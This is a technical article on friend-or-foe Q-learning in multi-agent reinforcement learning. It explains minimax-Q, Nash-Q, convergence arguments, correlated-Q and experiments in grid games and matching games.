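# Friend-or-foe learning: how learning agents classify others as helpful, hostile or mixed

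## Players, games and the meanings of friend and foe

Friend-or-foe learning belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards while other decision-makers act in the same environment. Such an agent (the learner) does better if it can tell whether another player will help it, hinder it, or do some of each. The other player may be a program, a person, or a part of the environment that responds to the learner's actions. Researchers often call it the opponent even when it is friendly. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005), say they do not mean the word to imply an adversary.

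A learner usually has to act before it knows whether another player is a friend or a foe. Suppose both players pick left or right at the same time, and the learner gets 1 point if the picks match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the other player has also watched long enough to know the learner's habits. If that player wants to help, the learner should pick left every time, so that the other player can do the same and the learner gets 1 point a round. If the other player wants to do harm, it will respond to a learner that always picks left by always picking right, and the learner will get nothing. Against such a player the learner should toss a fair coin, which earns 0.5 a round on average whatever the other player does. Mistaking a friend for a foe therefore lowers the learner's average from 1 to 0.5, and mistaking a foe for a friend lowers it from 0.5 to 0.

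Most players react less completely than that. In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) simulated four two-armed slot machines that each hid a reward behind one arm before every pull. They played each machine for 1,000 rounds by coin toss and for another 1,000 on a fixed schedule that pulled each arm 500 times. Coin tossing earns about 0.5 a pull on every machine. The schedule also earned about 0.5 on a machine that did not react to the learner's strategy. It did better on a friendly machine (their formula gives about 0.72) and worse on two hostile machines of different strength (about 0.28 and 0.13).

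Michael Littman found a similar trade-off much earlier in a small grid soccer game, described in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). He trained one policy with an ordinary learning rule and another with a cautious rule designed for the opponent's most damaging reply. Both trained against an opponent that moved at random, and both won over 99% of their games against it. But in 100,000 steps the ordinary policy finished 11,300 games and the cautious one only 6,500, so caution slowed play against a harmless opponent. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The cautious policy still won 35% of its games. The ordinary policy won none, because its moves were deterministic and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

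### Games and payoffs

The usual model is the stochastic game. At each step, all players choose actions at the same time, and their combined choices are called the joint action. The current state and the joint action determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A player's strategy, or policy, is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance and may depend on what has happened so far. With a single player, the model reduces to the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a single state, it reduces to one game that the players repeat. Littman's 1994 paper used the name "Markov games". In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman regrets the choice, having later learned that "stochastic games" was the better-known name and that these games date from 1953, before Markov decision processes.

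Games can first be roughly sorted by how the players' payoffs relate. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff. In a zero-sum game, which here always has two players, one player's gain is the other's loss. Constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, behave the same way, because subtracting a constant from everyone's payoff doesn't change anyone's preferences. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The term general-sum covers all games, whatever their payoffs.

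Changing only the rewards can change the type of game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that move around a grid and collect items, some of which take two agents to collect. If every agent gets a point whenever anyone collects an item, the game is common-interest. If only the agents that collected the item get the point, the game is no longer common-interest, and a nearby agent may be a partner for one item and a competitor for the next.

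Current work still relies on this old division. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) sets out the three cases for games in which players see only part of the state. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena for testing language-model agents, includes four games selected partly by whether their incentives are cooperative, competitive or mixed. Among them are a zero-sum contest over battlefields and a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which the agents exchange messages before each decision. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of models that handle both images and text, uses the same division and links each type to different skills: dividing up the work in cooperative games, resisting exploitation in competitive ones, and balancing self-interest against the common good in mixed ones.

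Two small games will come up repeatedly. One is the matching game from the opening example, with these payoffs for the learner:

| | Other player picks left | Other player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner picks left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Learner picks right** | 0 | 1 |

The table omits the other player's payoff, and that payoff decides what kind of game this is. If the other player also gets 1 for a match, the game is common-interest. If it gets 1 for a mismatch, the two payoffs always add up to 1 and the interests are directly opposed. The learner's own table is identical in the two versions. (The opposed version also exposes a loose end in *VS-Bench*, whose formula counts a game as mixed-motive if some joint action gives unequal rewards with a sum other than zero. Read literally, that would make this purely competitive game a mixed-motive one.)

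The other game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004). The learner's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Learner defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so their interests partly align. But each would also like to defect while the other cooperates, which puts their interests in conflict.

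A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against the others' given strategies. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best response, since it earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. The only equilibrium of the one-round dilemma is mutual defection, which earns each player 1, although mutual cooperation would earn each of them 3. The common-interest matching game has three equilibria, in which both players pick left, both pick right, or both toss coins. In the opposed version, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss coins.

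The security value is the highest average payoff the learner can guarantee itself whatever the others do. It is 0.5 in both versions of the matching game and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. A learner that settles for its security value is safe, but it may earn much less than it could. Powers and Shoham give the example of rock-paper-scissors tournaments. Playing at random is the game's only equilibrium and nobody can exploit it, but tournament winners spot and exploit other players' patterns without becoming predictable themselves.

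### Learning when someone else is learning too

Game theorists usually assume that the players know the whole payoff table. Albrecht and colleagues explain that researchers who study learning agents usually assume a learner does not know the others' reward functions, or even its own, and has to work from the rewards it receives and whatever it can observe.

The classic method for doing so with a single agent is Q-learning. The learner keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, its estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. When action $a$ brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the learner updates the estimate:

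$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The new evidence, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers $\alpha$ slowly enough, the estimates converge to the true values.

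That guarantee assumes an environment with fixed rules. Another player that adapts breaks the assumption, because the same action in the same state can earn a high reward at one time and a low one later. For example, a learner in the matching game with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no weight on future rounds might have learned to value left at 0.9 and right at 0.1. If the other player now switches to right and stays there, the learner will keep picking left for 21 rounds, earning nothing, before its estimate for left falls below the one for right, and a hostile player could then switch back to left.

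A learner can sometimes do well while ignoring the other player. In *Learning with friends and foes*, Sekaran and Sen (1994) had two Q-learners push the same block without exchanging information or modelling each other. When the two shared a goal, they got the block there in every run after about 400 trials. When their goals conflicted, a much stronger agent won, while two equally strong agents ended up pushing the block along a path midway between the ones they wanted. The agents used the same learning rule in both cases and never classified each other as friend or foe. With this rule, though, when the weaker agent's pushes were more varied, the stronger one could settle on a poor action after a few unlucky early rewards and fail to use its advantage.

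A learner can instead take the other player into account by keeping joint-action Q-values, one estimate for each combination of its own action and the other player's. In the matching game, it would store separate values for "left, when the other player picks left" and "left, when the other player picks right", and a change in the other player's habits would not distort either value. But the update needs a value for the next state, which depends on what the other player will do there. Labelling the other player can supply an assumption about that behaviour. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, built an algorithm that uses two such labels. It assumes that a friend acts to maximise the learner's payoff and a foe acts to minimise it.

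### What the labels can mean

"Friend" and "foe" sound like plain words, but researchers use them, or close relatives of them, for at least four different things.

One meaning of "friend" and "foe" depends on how the players' payoffs are related. A player whose payoff rises and falls with the learner's is a friend, and a player with the opposite payoff is a foe, however well or badly either of them plays. This meaning is well founded in two-player zero-sum games, because a player that pursues its own interest is also minimising the learner's payoff. Ortega and Legg point out that the word "adversary" lacks this basis in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects on a cooperating learner cuts the learner's payoff from 3 to 0, but it may be doing so only to raise its own from 3 to 4. Whether that makes it a foe is partly a matter of definition.

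Another approach, taken by Powers and Shoham, classifies the other player by its strategy rather than its interests. Their 2004 algorithm targets stationary opponents, which draw their action from the same distribution every round. Their 2005 paper extends the target to opponents whose choice depends only on the last few rounds. That class includes tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the other side's previous move. The class matters because it changes the best response. Against any stationary player in the dilemma, even one that always cooperates, the learner earns most by defecting. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns an average of 1 per round in the long run, while constant cooperation earns 3. Tit-for-tat is hard to classify as a friend or a foe because its treatment of the learner depends on the learner's own moves.

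Ortega and Legg classify the other player by how it reacts to the learner. They compare the strategy it would follow if it ignored the learner with the one it follows once it has some information about the learner's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the learner mostly plays scissors, a friendly player shifts towards paper and a hostile one towards rock. A player that doesn't shift at all is indifferent, even if its fixed strategy suits the learner very well. The reaction parameter is a single number that gives the direction and strength of the shift. The definition can also be applied to the learner. If it responds to a slot machine's choices, it counts as friendly to the machine when the machine is assigned the goal of paying out, and hostile when the assigned goal is to keep the money.

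Finally, friend and foe can be hidden team roles. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, study the board game Avalon, in which three of the five players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know who is on which side, while an ordinary member of the Resistance knows only its own role. The roles determine whose interests coincide before anyone moves, but the learner can't see them and has to infer them from how the others play. A foe has good reason to play deceptively. For example, a Spy on a mission may let it succeed in order to look trustworthy.

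These meanings can conflict when applied to the same player. Suppose that in the opposed version of the matching game, where the other player profits from a mismatch, that player picks left 80% of the time out of habit, whatever the learner does. It is a foe by its payoffs, but its behaviour is stationary and its reaction to the learner is indifferent. If the players were labelled by team, they would be on opposite teams. Yet a learner that always picks left earns 0.8 a round, while one that goes by the payoffs and tosses a coin earns only its security value of 0.5.

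The opposite case is a well-meaning partner in the common-interest version that picks left or right at random and never adjusts. The two share every point, but the learner can average no more than 0.5 a round, less than it gets from the rival. The payoffs still matter if the partner or the rival starts to learn. The partner would move towards the learner's choice, which could raise the 0.5 to 1. The rival would move away from it, and if the learner kept picking left, its 0.8 would fall towards 0.

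## Friend-or-foe Q-learning: learning values when the labels are given

Friend-or-foe Q-learning takes the label as given. Before learning starts, somebody tells the learner whether the other player is a friend or a foe, and the learner uses that to fill the gap in the joint-action update. Write $a$ for the learner's action and $b$ for the other player's. After a round in state $s$ that pays $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the learner sets

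$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

This is the ordinary Q-learning rule with one more index in the table and with $V(s')$, the value of the next state, in place of the maximum over the learner's own actions. With a second player, the learner may not get the cooperation it needs to obtain the largest estimated value. Before 2001 researchers had two main ways to compute $V(s')$. One worked only in zero-sum games, and the other had a convergence proof that covered few games beyond zero-sum and common-interest ones.

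### Minimax-Q and zero-sum games

Minimax-Q is the cautious rule that Littman tested in the 1994 soccer game. It treats the learner's estimates for a state as the payoff table of a one-round game and values the state at that game's security value:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{b} \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,b)$$

Here $\pi$ is a mixed strategy, which plays each action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$. The learner chooses $\pi$, and the other player then chooses the most damaging reply. The minimum only needs to cover single actions, because no randomised reply to a fixed $\pi$ does more damage than the worst single action.

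Finding the best mix is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all linear. The unknowns are the probabilities and a number $v$, the guaranteed payoff:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b) \ge v \ \text{ for every } b, \qquad \sum_a \pi(a) = 1, \qquad \pi(a) \ge 0$$

Each action of the other player adds a constraint that the learner must average at least $v$ against it. For rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the solution is to play each action with probability 1/3, which gives $v = 0$.

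During training, the soccer learner usually drew its action from its current mix, but with probability 0.2 it picked one at random so that it kept trying every action. After each step it updated one entry, solved the linear programme for that state again and lowered the learning rate slightly. Littman called the repeated linear programming "somewhat problematic" because of the computation it required. Games with alternating turns, such as draughts or Go, don't need it, because the second player has already seen the first move. Randomising therefore gains nothing, and the learner can use a plain maximum and minimum instead.

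The proof that minimax-Q converges came later. Littman recalls in the retrospective that Csaba Szepesvári helped work out general conditions for convergence, which minimax-Q satisfied, and that the same conditions then applied to several other learning rules. In the limit, minimax-Q finds the correct values of any zero-sum game, whoever the learner trains against.

The soccer experiment shows how far a finite run can be from that limit. Littman hand-wrote a fixed opponent with simple rules for scoring and blocking. A minimax-Q policy trained against a copy of itself won 53.7% of its games against this opponent, and one trained against random play won 48.1%. The two figures should have been the same, and Littman attributed the difference to too little training, even after a million steps. The gap was much larger for ordinary Q-learning, which won 76.3% after training against a copy of itself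 and 26.1% after training against random play. Littman examined the better of these two Q-learning policies and found that its defence happened to be perfect against this opponent.

Minimax-Q can run in any two-player game, but it is justified only in zero-sum games. In other games, the learner still prepares for the reply that is worst for it, even though the other player may have no reason to choose that reply.

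### Nash-Q and the dispute over its convergence

In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) describe a method they first proposed in 1998. A Nash-Q learner keeps a table of joint-action Q-values for each player, including itself, so it has to observe everyone's rewards. It values the next state by treating the Q-values for that state as the payoffs of a one-round game and computing a Nash equilibrium of that game. Each player's equilibrium payoff is the state's value for that player.

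The trouble is that a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the common-interest matching game, the "Nash value" of the state could be 1 or 0.5, depending on whether the players use a matching equilibrium or the coin-tossing one. (Correlated-Q, a relative of Nash-Q that uses a broader kind of equilibrium, also has to choose among several.)

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the convergence theorem in its repaired form. The learner must try every joint action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates must fall at a suitable pace. In addition, one of these two conditions must hold:

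- Every one-round game that comes up during learning has a global optimum, a joint action that gives all the players their highest payoffs at once, and all players use it in their updates.
- Every one-round game that comes up during learning has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no player loses if the others deviate, and all players use that.

The original proof needed repair because it relied on a lemma that the Nash-Q update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Michael Bowling gave a counterexample to the lemma, located the flaw in its proof and proposed stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds.

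In the common-interest version of the matching game, left-left and right-right are global optima. There is also a saddle point where both players toss coins. Each then averages 0.5, and neither loses anything if the other does something else. Suppose two learners start with identical tables, but one values the state at a global optimum and the other values it at the saddle point. The first gets 1 and the second gets 0.5. A contraction would keep identical tables identical, but these differ after the first update. So even if every game along the way has an equilibrium of one kind or the other, the players also have to keep using the same kind.

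In their critical survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) report that Bowling, Littman, and Hu and Wellman themselves settled this dispute in later papers. They still find the result awkward because its conditions apply to the half-learned tables that arise during learning. A game is very unlikely to meet these conditions, and it is hard to check in advance whether it will. They add that natural examples are hard to find outside zero-sum and common-interest games. That seems slightly too strong for saddle points, since mutual defection in the one-round prisoner's dilemma is one. But their objection about half-learned tables applies to that game too, because early estimates may look nothing like the true payoffs. In practice, Nash-Q does better than the theorem guarantees. The conditions failed in both of Hu and Wellman's grid games, yet learning always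 converged in one and usually in the other.

### Two values in place of an equilibrium

Littman removed the equilibrium computation from the update. In friend-or-foe Q-learning, the label picks one of two formulas for the value of a state:

$$\text{Friend:}\quad V(s) = \max_{a,\,b}\; Q(s,a,b)$$

$$\text{Foe:}\quad V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{b} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,b)$$

The friend formula is ordinary Q-learning by a learner that acts as if it could choose the other player's action as well as its own. The foe formula is minimax-Q applied to games that need not be zero-sum. Both formulas use only the learner's own Q-table, so the learner has to observe the other player's actions but not its rewards. Shoham and colleagues suggest thinking of the method as two separate algorithms for two special classes of game.

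In a single round of the matching game, the friend value is 1, the largest entry in the table. For the foe value, let $p$ be the probability that the learner picks left. The linear programme maximises $v$ subject to two constraints, $p \ge v$ if the other player picks left and $1-p \ge v$ if it picks right. Adding them gives $1 \ge 2v$, so $v$ can't exceed 1/2, and the learner achieves this value by picking left or right with equal probability.

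If the players repeat the game forever and the discount factor is 0.9, each value must equal one round's payoff plus 0.9 times itself. The friend value solves $V = 1 + 0.9V$, which gives 10, and the foe value solves $V = 0.5 + 0.9V$, which gives 5. The table entries settle as follows:

| | Friend-learner | Foe-learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks match** | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 |
| **Picks differ** | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

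The two learners agree that a match is worth exactly 1 more than a mismatch. They disagree about everything that comes afterwards.

A single update shows the label at work. Suppose that partway through learning the table looks like this:

| | Other player picks left | Other player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner picks left** | 4 | 2 |
| **Learner picks right** | 1 | 5 |

Both players now pick left, and the learner receives 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and the game stays in its only state.

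A friend-learner values the state at its largest entry, 5. The new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the left-left entry moves from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 4.15.

A foe-learner has to solve the linear programme. If it picks left with probability $p$, it averages $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$ when the other player picks left, and $2p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 3p$ when the other player picks right. Raising $p$ increases the first average and reduces the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $p = 2/3$, which gives a value of 3. The new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the left-left entry moves from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 3.97. The estimate for this winning combination falls even though the learner has just won the round. Later updates will bring it back up towards 5.5, as the other entries rise too.

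After learning, a foe-learner plays the mixed strategy from its linear programme. A friend-learner plays its part of the best joint action, but in the matching game two joint actions tie for best, because left-left and right-right are both worth 10. If two friend-learners break the tie with separate coin flips, they match half the time and average 5, no more than a foe-learner would get. Shoham and colleagues make a related objection to Nash-Q. Players with several equally good equilibria need some outside device to coordinate on one, and if such a device exists, it is unclear why they should use learning to coordinate at all. A convention such as "take the first best joint action on the list" is enough when one designer builds both players, but it doesn't help a learner that meets a well-meaning stranger.

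### Several friends and foes

With more than two players, the rule merges each side into a team. The learner and its friends act together to maximise the learner's payoff, and the foes act together to minimise it. Write $x$ for a joint action of the learner and its friends, and $y$ for a joint action of the foes:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{y} \sum_{x} \pi(x)\, Q(s,x,y)$$

This value is the largest entry in the table if there are no foes, and the minimax value against all the others at once if there are no friends.

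The formula doesn't specify how the learner's team may randomise. For example, in a game with a learner, one friend and one foe, all three pick left or right at the same time. The learner scores 1 if it and its friend pick the same side and the foe picks the other, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the learner and its friend can both see a coin that the foe can't. They both pick left on heads and right on tails. Whatever the foe picks, the learner and friend pick the other side half the time, so the team secures 1/2. It can't secure more, because a foe that tosses its own coin picks the same side as them half the time, however they coordinate.

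Now suppose there is no shared coin. The learner picks left with probability $p$ and the friend, independently, with probability $q$. If the foe picks right, the learner scores with probability $pq$, and if the foe picks left, with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. Their product is $p(1-p) \times q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller of the two is at most 1/4. The learner and friend can reach this bound by each flipping a fair coin. Losing the shared coin therefore halves what the team can guarantee, although all three players' interests are unchanged.

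An implementation has to specify whether team members can coordinate their randomisation, and the choice affects the computation. If $\pi$ can be any distribution over the team's joint actions, the value can still be found by solving one linear programme. If each member has to randomise independently, the probabilities multiply and the problem is no longer linear. This choice doesn't matter for the foes, because the formula lets them reply to a known $\pi$, against which some fixed joint action is always at least as damaging as any randomised one.

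The table also grows quickly with the number of players and actions. It needs eight entries per state for three players with two actions each, and 100,000 for five players with ten actions each. A Nash-Q learner would need that many entries for every player.

### Why learning always converges

The update is a contraction under either label. If corresponding entries in two tables differ by at most $D$, their largest entries also differ by at most $D$, and so do the friend values. For the foe value, the average payoff for any given mix and reply is a weighted average of table entries, so it also differs by at most $D$ between the tables. This bound still holds after taking the worst reply and then the best mix. The update multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma$ and adds the same reward for both tables, so the new evidence from the two tables differs by at most $\gamma D$ on average.

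Therefore, exactly one table stays the same on average under the update, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. In the matching game with a friend label, a learner that starts at 0 and fully replaces every entry at each step gets state values of 1, 1.9 and 2.71. Their distance from 10 shrinks by a tenth each time. Real learning is noisier, because each round updates only one entry and the next state may be random. The standard conditions on learning rates deal with this noise. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the estimates can move any distance, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out.

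This argument doesn't work for Nash-Q in general, because the Nash-Q value can jump when the players switch between equilibria. The friend and foe values never jump, because even when a table has several best joint actions or several best mixes, they all have the same value. The argument also places no conditions on the half-learned tables, so it doesn't need the restriction that Shoham and colleagues found so awkward. Rawat accordingly describes friend-or-foe Q-learning as always converging, provided the learner knows the relationship in advance.

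"Always" still depends on the assumption that the players keep trying every joint action in every state, and the learner controls only half of each joint action. Suppose a foe-learner in the repeated matching game starts with 1 in every entry, as Littman's soccer learner did, and the other player always picks left. The entries for the other player's right never change. The foe value then stays at 1 instead of reaching 5, because the formula still allows for a reply of right.

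### What the learned values guarantee

Convergence means that the learned values settle. Whether they describe how the game will go depends on whether the game has one of two special kinds of equilibrium.

A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every player gets its highest possible payoff in the game. The payoffs can differ between players, but the same joint strategy must be best for all of them. An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no change of strategy by the other players, alone or in combination, lowers a player's payoff. These are the global optimum and the saddle point of the Nash-Q theorem, but here the conditions apply to the game itself, with long-run payoffs from every state, and not to the intermediate Q-tables produced during learning.

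If a game has a coordination equilibrium, the friend value equals the learner's payoff there, because both are the learner's highest possible payoff. If a game has an adversarial equilibrium, the foe value equals the learner's payoff there. The learner can guarantee that payoff by playing its part of the equilibrium, whatever the others do. It can't guarantee more, because no other strategy earns it more when the others play their parts. All adversarial equilibria of a game therefore give the learner the same payoff.

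The common-interest matching game has both kinds of equilibrium, so 10 and 5 are both equilibrium values. The opposed version has only the adversarial equilibrium, in which both players toss coins. A friend-learner in the opposed version still converges to 10, but the other player has no reason to choose the actions that would give it that payoff.

The two values also differ in what they guarantee when the other player does something unexpected. A foe-learner that follows its learned mix earns at least $V(s)$ on average from state $s$ onwards, whatever the other player does. In each state, the mix ensures that the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state averages at least the value of the current state. Applying this from state to state extends the guarantee to the whole future. In the matching game, the foe-learner averages at least 5 against a friend, a rival or a player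 that picks at random.

The friend value is an upper bound. By the same argument with the inequality reversed, the learner can't get more than 10 on average, however both players behave. But a friend-learner that always picks left gets 10 only if the other player also picks left, and gets 0 if the other player always picks right. The most a learner could earn against any particular stationary player lies between its foe value and its friend value, and neither label determines where.

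The foe guarantee holds for exact values and is only approximate when the values are. Littman's soccer game is fair, so an optimal policy should have broken even against the challengers he trained. The minimax-Q policy won 37.5% of its games against them when it had trained against a copy of itself, slightly more than when it had trained against random play. Ordinary Q-learning won no games with either kind of training, so even the approximate guarantee helped considerably.

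### The labels are an input

Friend-or-foe Q-learning never changes a label. The learner uses the other player's actions only to determine which entry to update. How often the other player chooses each action affects how quickly the estimates settle but not where they settle, as long as every joint action keeps occurring. The foe value still converges to 5 if a supposed foe matches the learner's pick a thousand times in a row, and the friend value still converges to 10 if a supposed friend avoids the learner's pick just as many times in a row.

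Other learning rules do use that information. Shoham and colleagues describe one by Claus and Boutilier, in which the learner counts how often the other player has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and values a state by its best action against them:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_b P(s,b)\, Q(s,a,b)$$

In the matching game, this gives a one-round value of 0.8 against a player that picks left 80% of the time, compared with a friend value of 1 and a foe value of 0.5. The value is more accurate, but the learner gives up the guarantee. Littman noted in 1994 that an opponent can lead an adapting learner into a poor policy and then exploit it.

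A correct label can speed up learning. Adams, Padmanabhan and Shekhar (2020), in *Resolving Implicit Coordination in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Deep Q-Networks*, replaced the tables with neural networks and report that knowing the type of game led to faster convergence than Nash-Q. A thesis titled *Analysis of Soft Friend or Foe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Multiagent Environment* replaces the fixed label with one based on the correlation between the two players' returns, so that a player can count as partly friend and partly foe.

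*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) presents a learning rule that makes no assumption about the type of game, so the learner does not need a friend-or-foe label. The paper proves that the rule converges to approximate equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and in common-interest games with any number of players, with an error proportional to how often the players explore. The proof does not cover mixed-motive games.

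## Checking whether the labels suit the game

The designer of a friend-or-foe learner can check the label by comparing the learner's learned values with the rewards it then earns. In the matching game, a friend-learner's learned values predict 1 point a round. If it earns far less, the other player may be a rival or a friend that breaks ties differently, but the shortfall alone doesn't show which.

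### Three grid games

Greenwald and Hall made this kind of comparison in *Correlated Q-Learning* (2003). In their game, two players start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid and simultaneously move one cell at a time. A player that reaches its goal scores 100 points and ends the game, and both score if they reach their goals on the same move. If both try to enter the same cell and it isn't a goal, neither moves and each loses a point. After training, Greenwald and Hall had each pair of learners make 10,000 moves, starting a new game whenever one ended.

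In the first game, each player's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start. Both can get there in four moves without obstructing each other. Two ordinary Q-learners did this and averaged 100 points each per game. Two friend-learners collided on every move, so they never finished a game and ended with a total of −10,000 each. Two foe-learners hid in corners, so they never finished a game either and scored 0.

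The foe-learners' behaviour follows from their label. Each acts as if the other will block its way and make it lose a point per collision, and in a corner it can at least avoid losing points.

The friend-learners' failure is more surprising, because the friend label suits this game and the friend values are correct. But, as in the matching game, several joint strategies tie for best, and each learner picks one and assumes that the other will go along with it. If both pick a route through the same cell, they collide, and because training is over, they will collide again on the next move.

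The second game has a single goal in the middle of the top row, and a barrier above each starting corner that stops half of all attempts to cross it. The centre route has no barrier, but only one player can take it. That player always scores 100, while the one going up the side has a 1/2 chance of arriving in time and averages 50. Ordinary Q-learners settled into this arrangement, scoring 49 and 100. Foe-learners averaged 67 and 68. Those scores fit two players who both avoid the centre and keep trying their barriers. In each round of attempts, a given player gets through with probability 1/2 and at least one gets through with probability 3/4, so each player is among the first through with probability 2/3, which gives an average of about 67. Friend-learners both went for the centre and again collided for all 10,000 moves.

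The third game removes the barriers and changes the rewards. A player that opens by moving to the centre gets 25 points, a collision there costs each player 50, and if both avoid the centre they get 20 each. Including the 100 points for the goal, the opening move has these payoffs, with the learner's first:

| | Other player takes the side | Other player takes the centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner takes the side** | 120, 120 | 100, 125 |
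| **Learner takes the centre** | 125, 100 | −25, −25, then both try again |

Both foe-learners took the side and got 120 each. This isn't an equilibrium, since either could have got 125 by switching to the centre, but their total of 240 is higher than the 225 that two ordinary Q-learners got by splitting the routes. The foe label is wrong here because a player that forces a collision also hurts itself. The error shows in the rewards, since taking the side guarantees only 100 and the foe-learners kept getting 120.

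### Correlated-Q and its signal

Greenwald and Hall's own method, correlated-Q, works like Nash-Q but values the next state at a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a device draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what its instruction reveals about the others' actions. In the second grid game, for example, the device could toss a coin to decide who takes the centre. Each player would average 75, compared with 67 for the foe-learners, and a player sent to the side would have no reason to disobey, because going to the centre would cause a collision.

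The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so a learner can find one by linear programming. There are usually many, and Greenwald and Hall tried several rules for choosing among them, such as maximising the players' total payoff or the worst-off player's payoff. When a central program chose for both players, each correlated-Q player scored 100 in the first game. In the third game, each player using the version that maximises the total scored about 116, slightly less than the foe-learners, whose play didn't have to be an equilibrium.

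In their 2003 survey, Shoham and colleagues accepted the assumption of a correlating device but doubted that the players would have access to the particular signal that the computed equilibrium requires. They also noted that correlated-Q had no convergence proof. In experiments, it converged to equilibria that didn't use correlation. Theorists have since made progress with a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each player must decide whether to obey the device before hearing its instruction. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) is part of this work.

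### Friends that don't find the best joint action

Friend-learners can fail because they disagree about which of several best joint actions to take, or because they never discover the best one. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, tested remedies for both problems. Their first game is a common-interest version of the diagonal grid game, in which both players receive 48 points once both are at their goals. The shortest solution takes four steps, and the game has 11 optimal equilibria. They ran each version of friend-Q 100 times, for 10 million rounds each, and checked how the players would act without exploration.

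| How the two friend-learners coordinate | Trials that found a four-step policy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 62 |
| A shared order for breaking ties | 49 |
| Exploring at the same moments, but each choosing its own exploratory action | 47 |
| A shared tie-breaking order, and exploring together by taking the least-tried joint action | 100 |

The shared tie-breaking order seems to have made things worse. Bab and Brafman suggest that early disagreements served as extra exploration, and that exact ties were rare later, once the estimates differed. The drop from 62 to 49 may also be luck. With 100 trials of each version, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time even if the two were equally good. The perfect score for coordinated exploration is far too high to be luck.

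A second game shows more clearly why exploration needs coordination. The players have to move a heavy object together. They get 27 points for taking it to a nearby corner in three steps, or 80 for taking it to a far corner in eight. The far corner is better because it earns 10 points a step instead of 9. All 100 pairs that coordinated their exploration learned to go there, but none of the 100 pairs that shared only a tie-breaking order did.

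Once the players have settled on the near corner, neither can discover the far one alone, since it takes two to move the object. If each independently explores on 1% of its moves, both explore at once on only one move in 10,000. The problem gets worse if exploration declines over time. A learner that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will keep exploring forever, because those probabilities add up to infinity. But two such learners explore together with probability $1/t^2$, which adds up to about 1.64, so they can expect fewer than two joint explorations in an endless game. Friend-Q's convergence depends on every joint action continuing to occur, and this exploration schedule breaks that condition.

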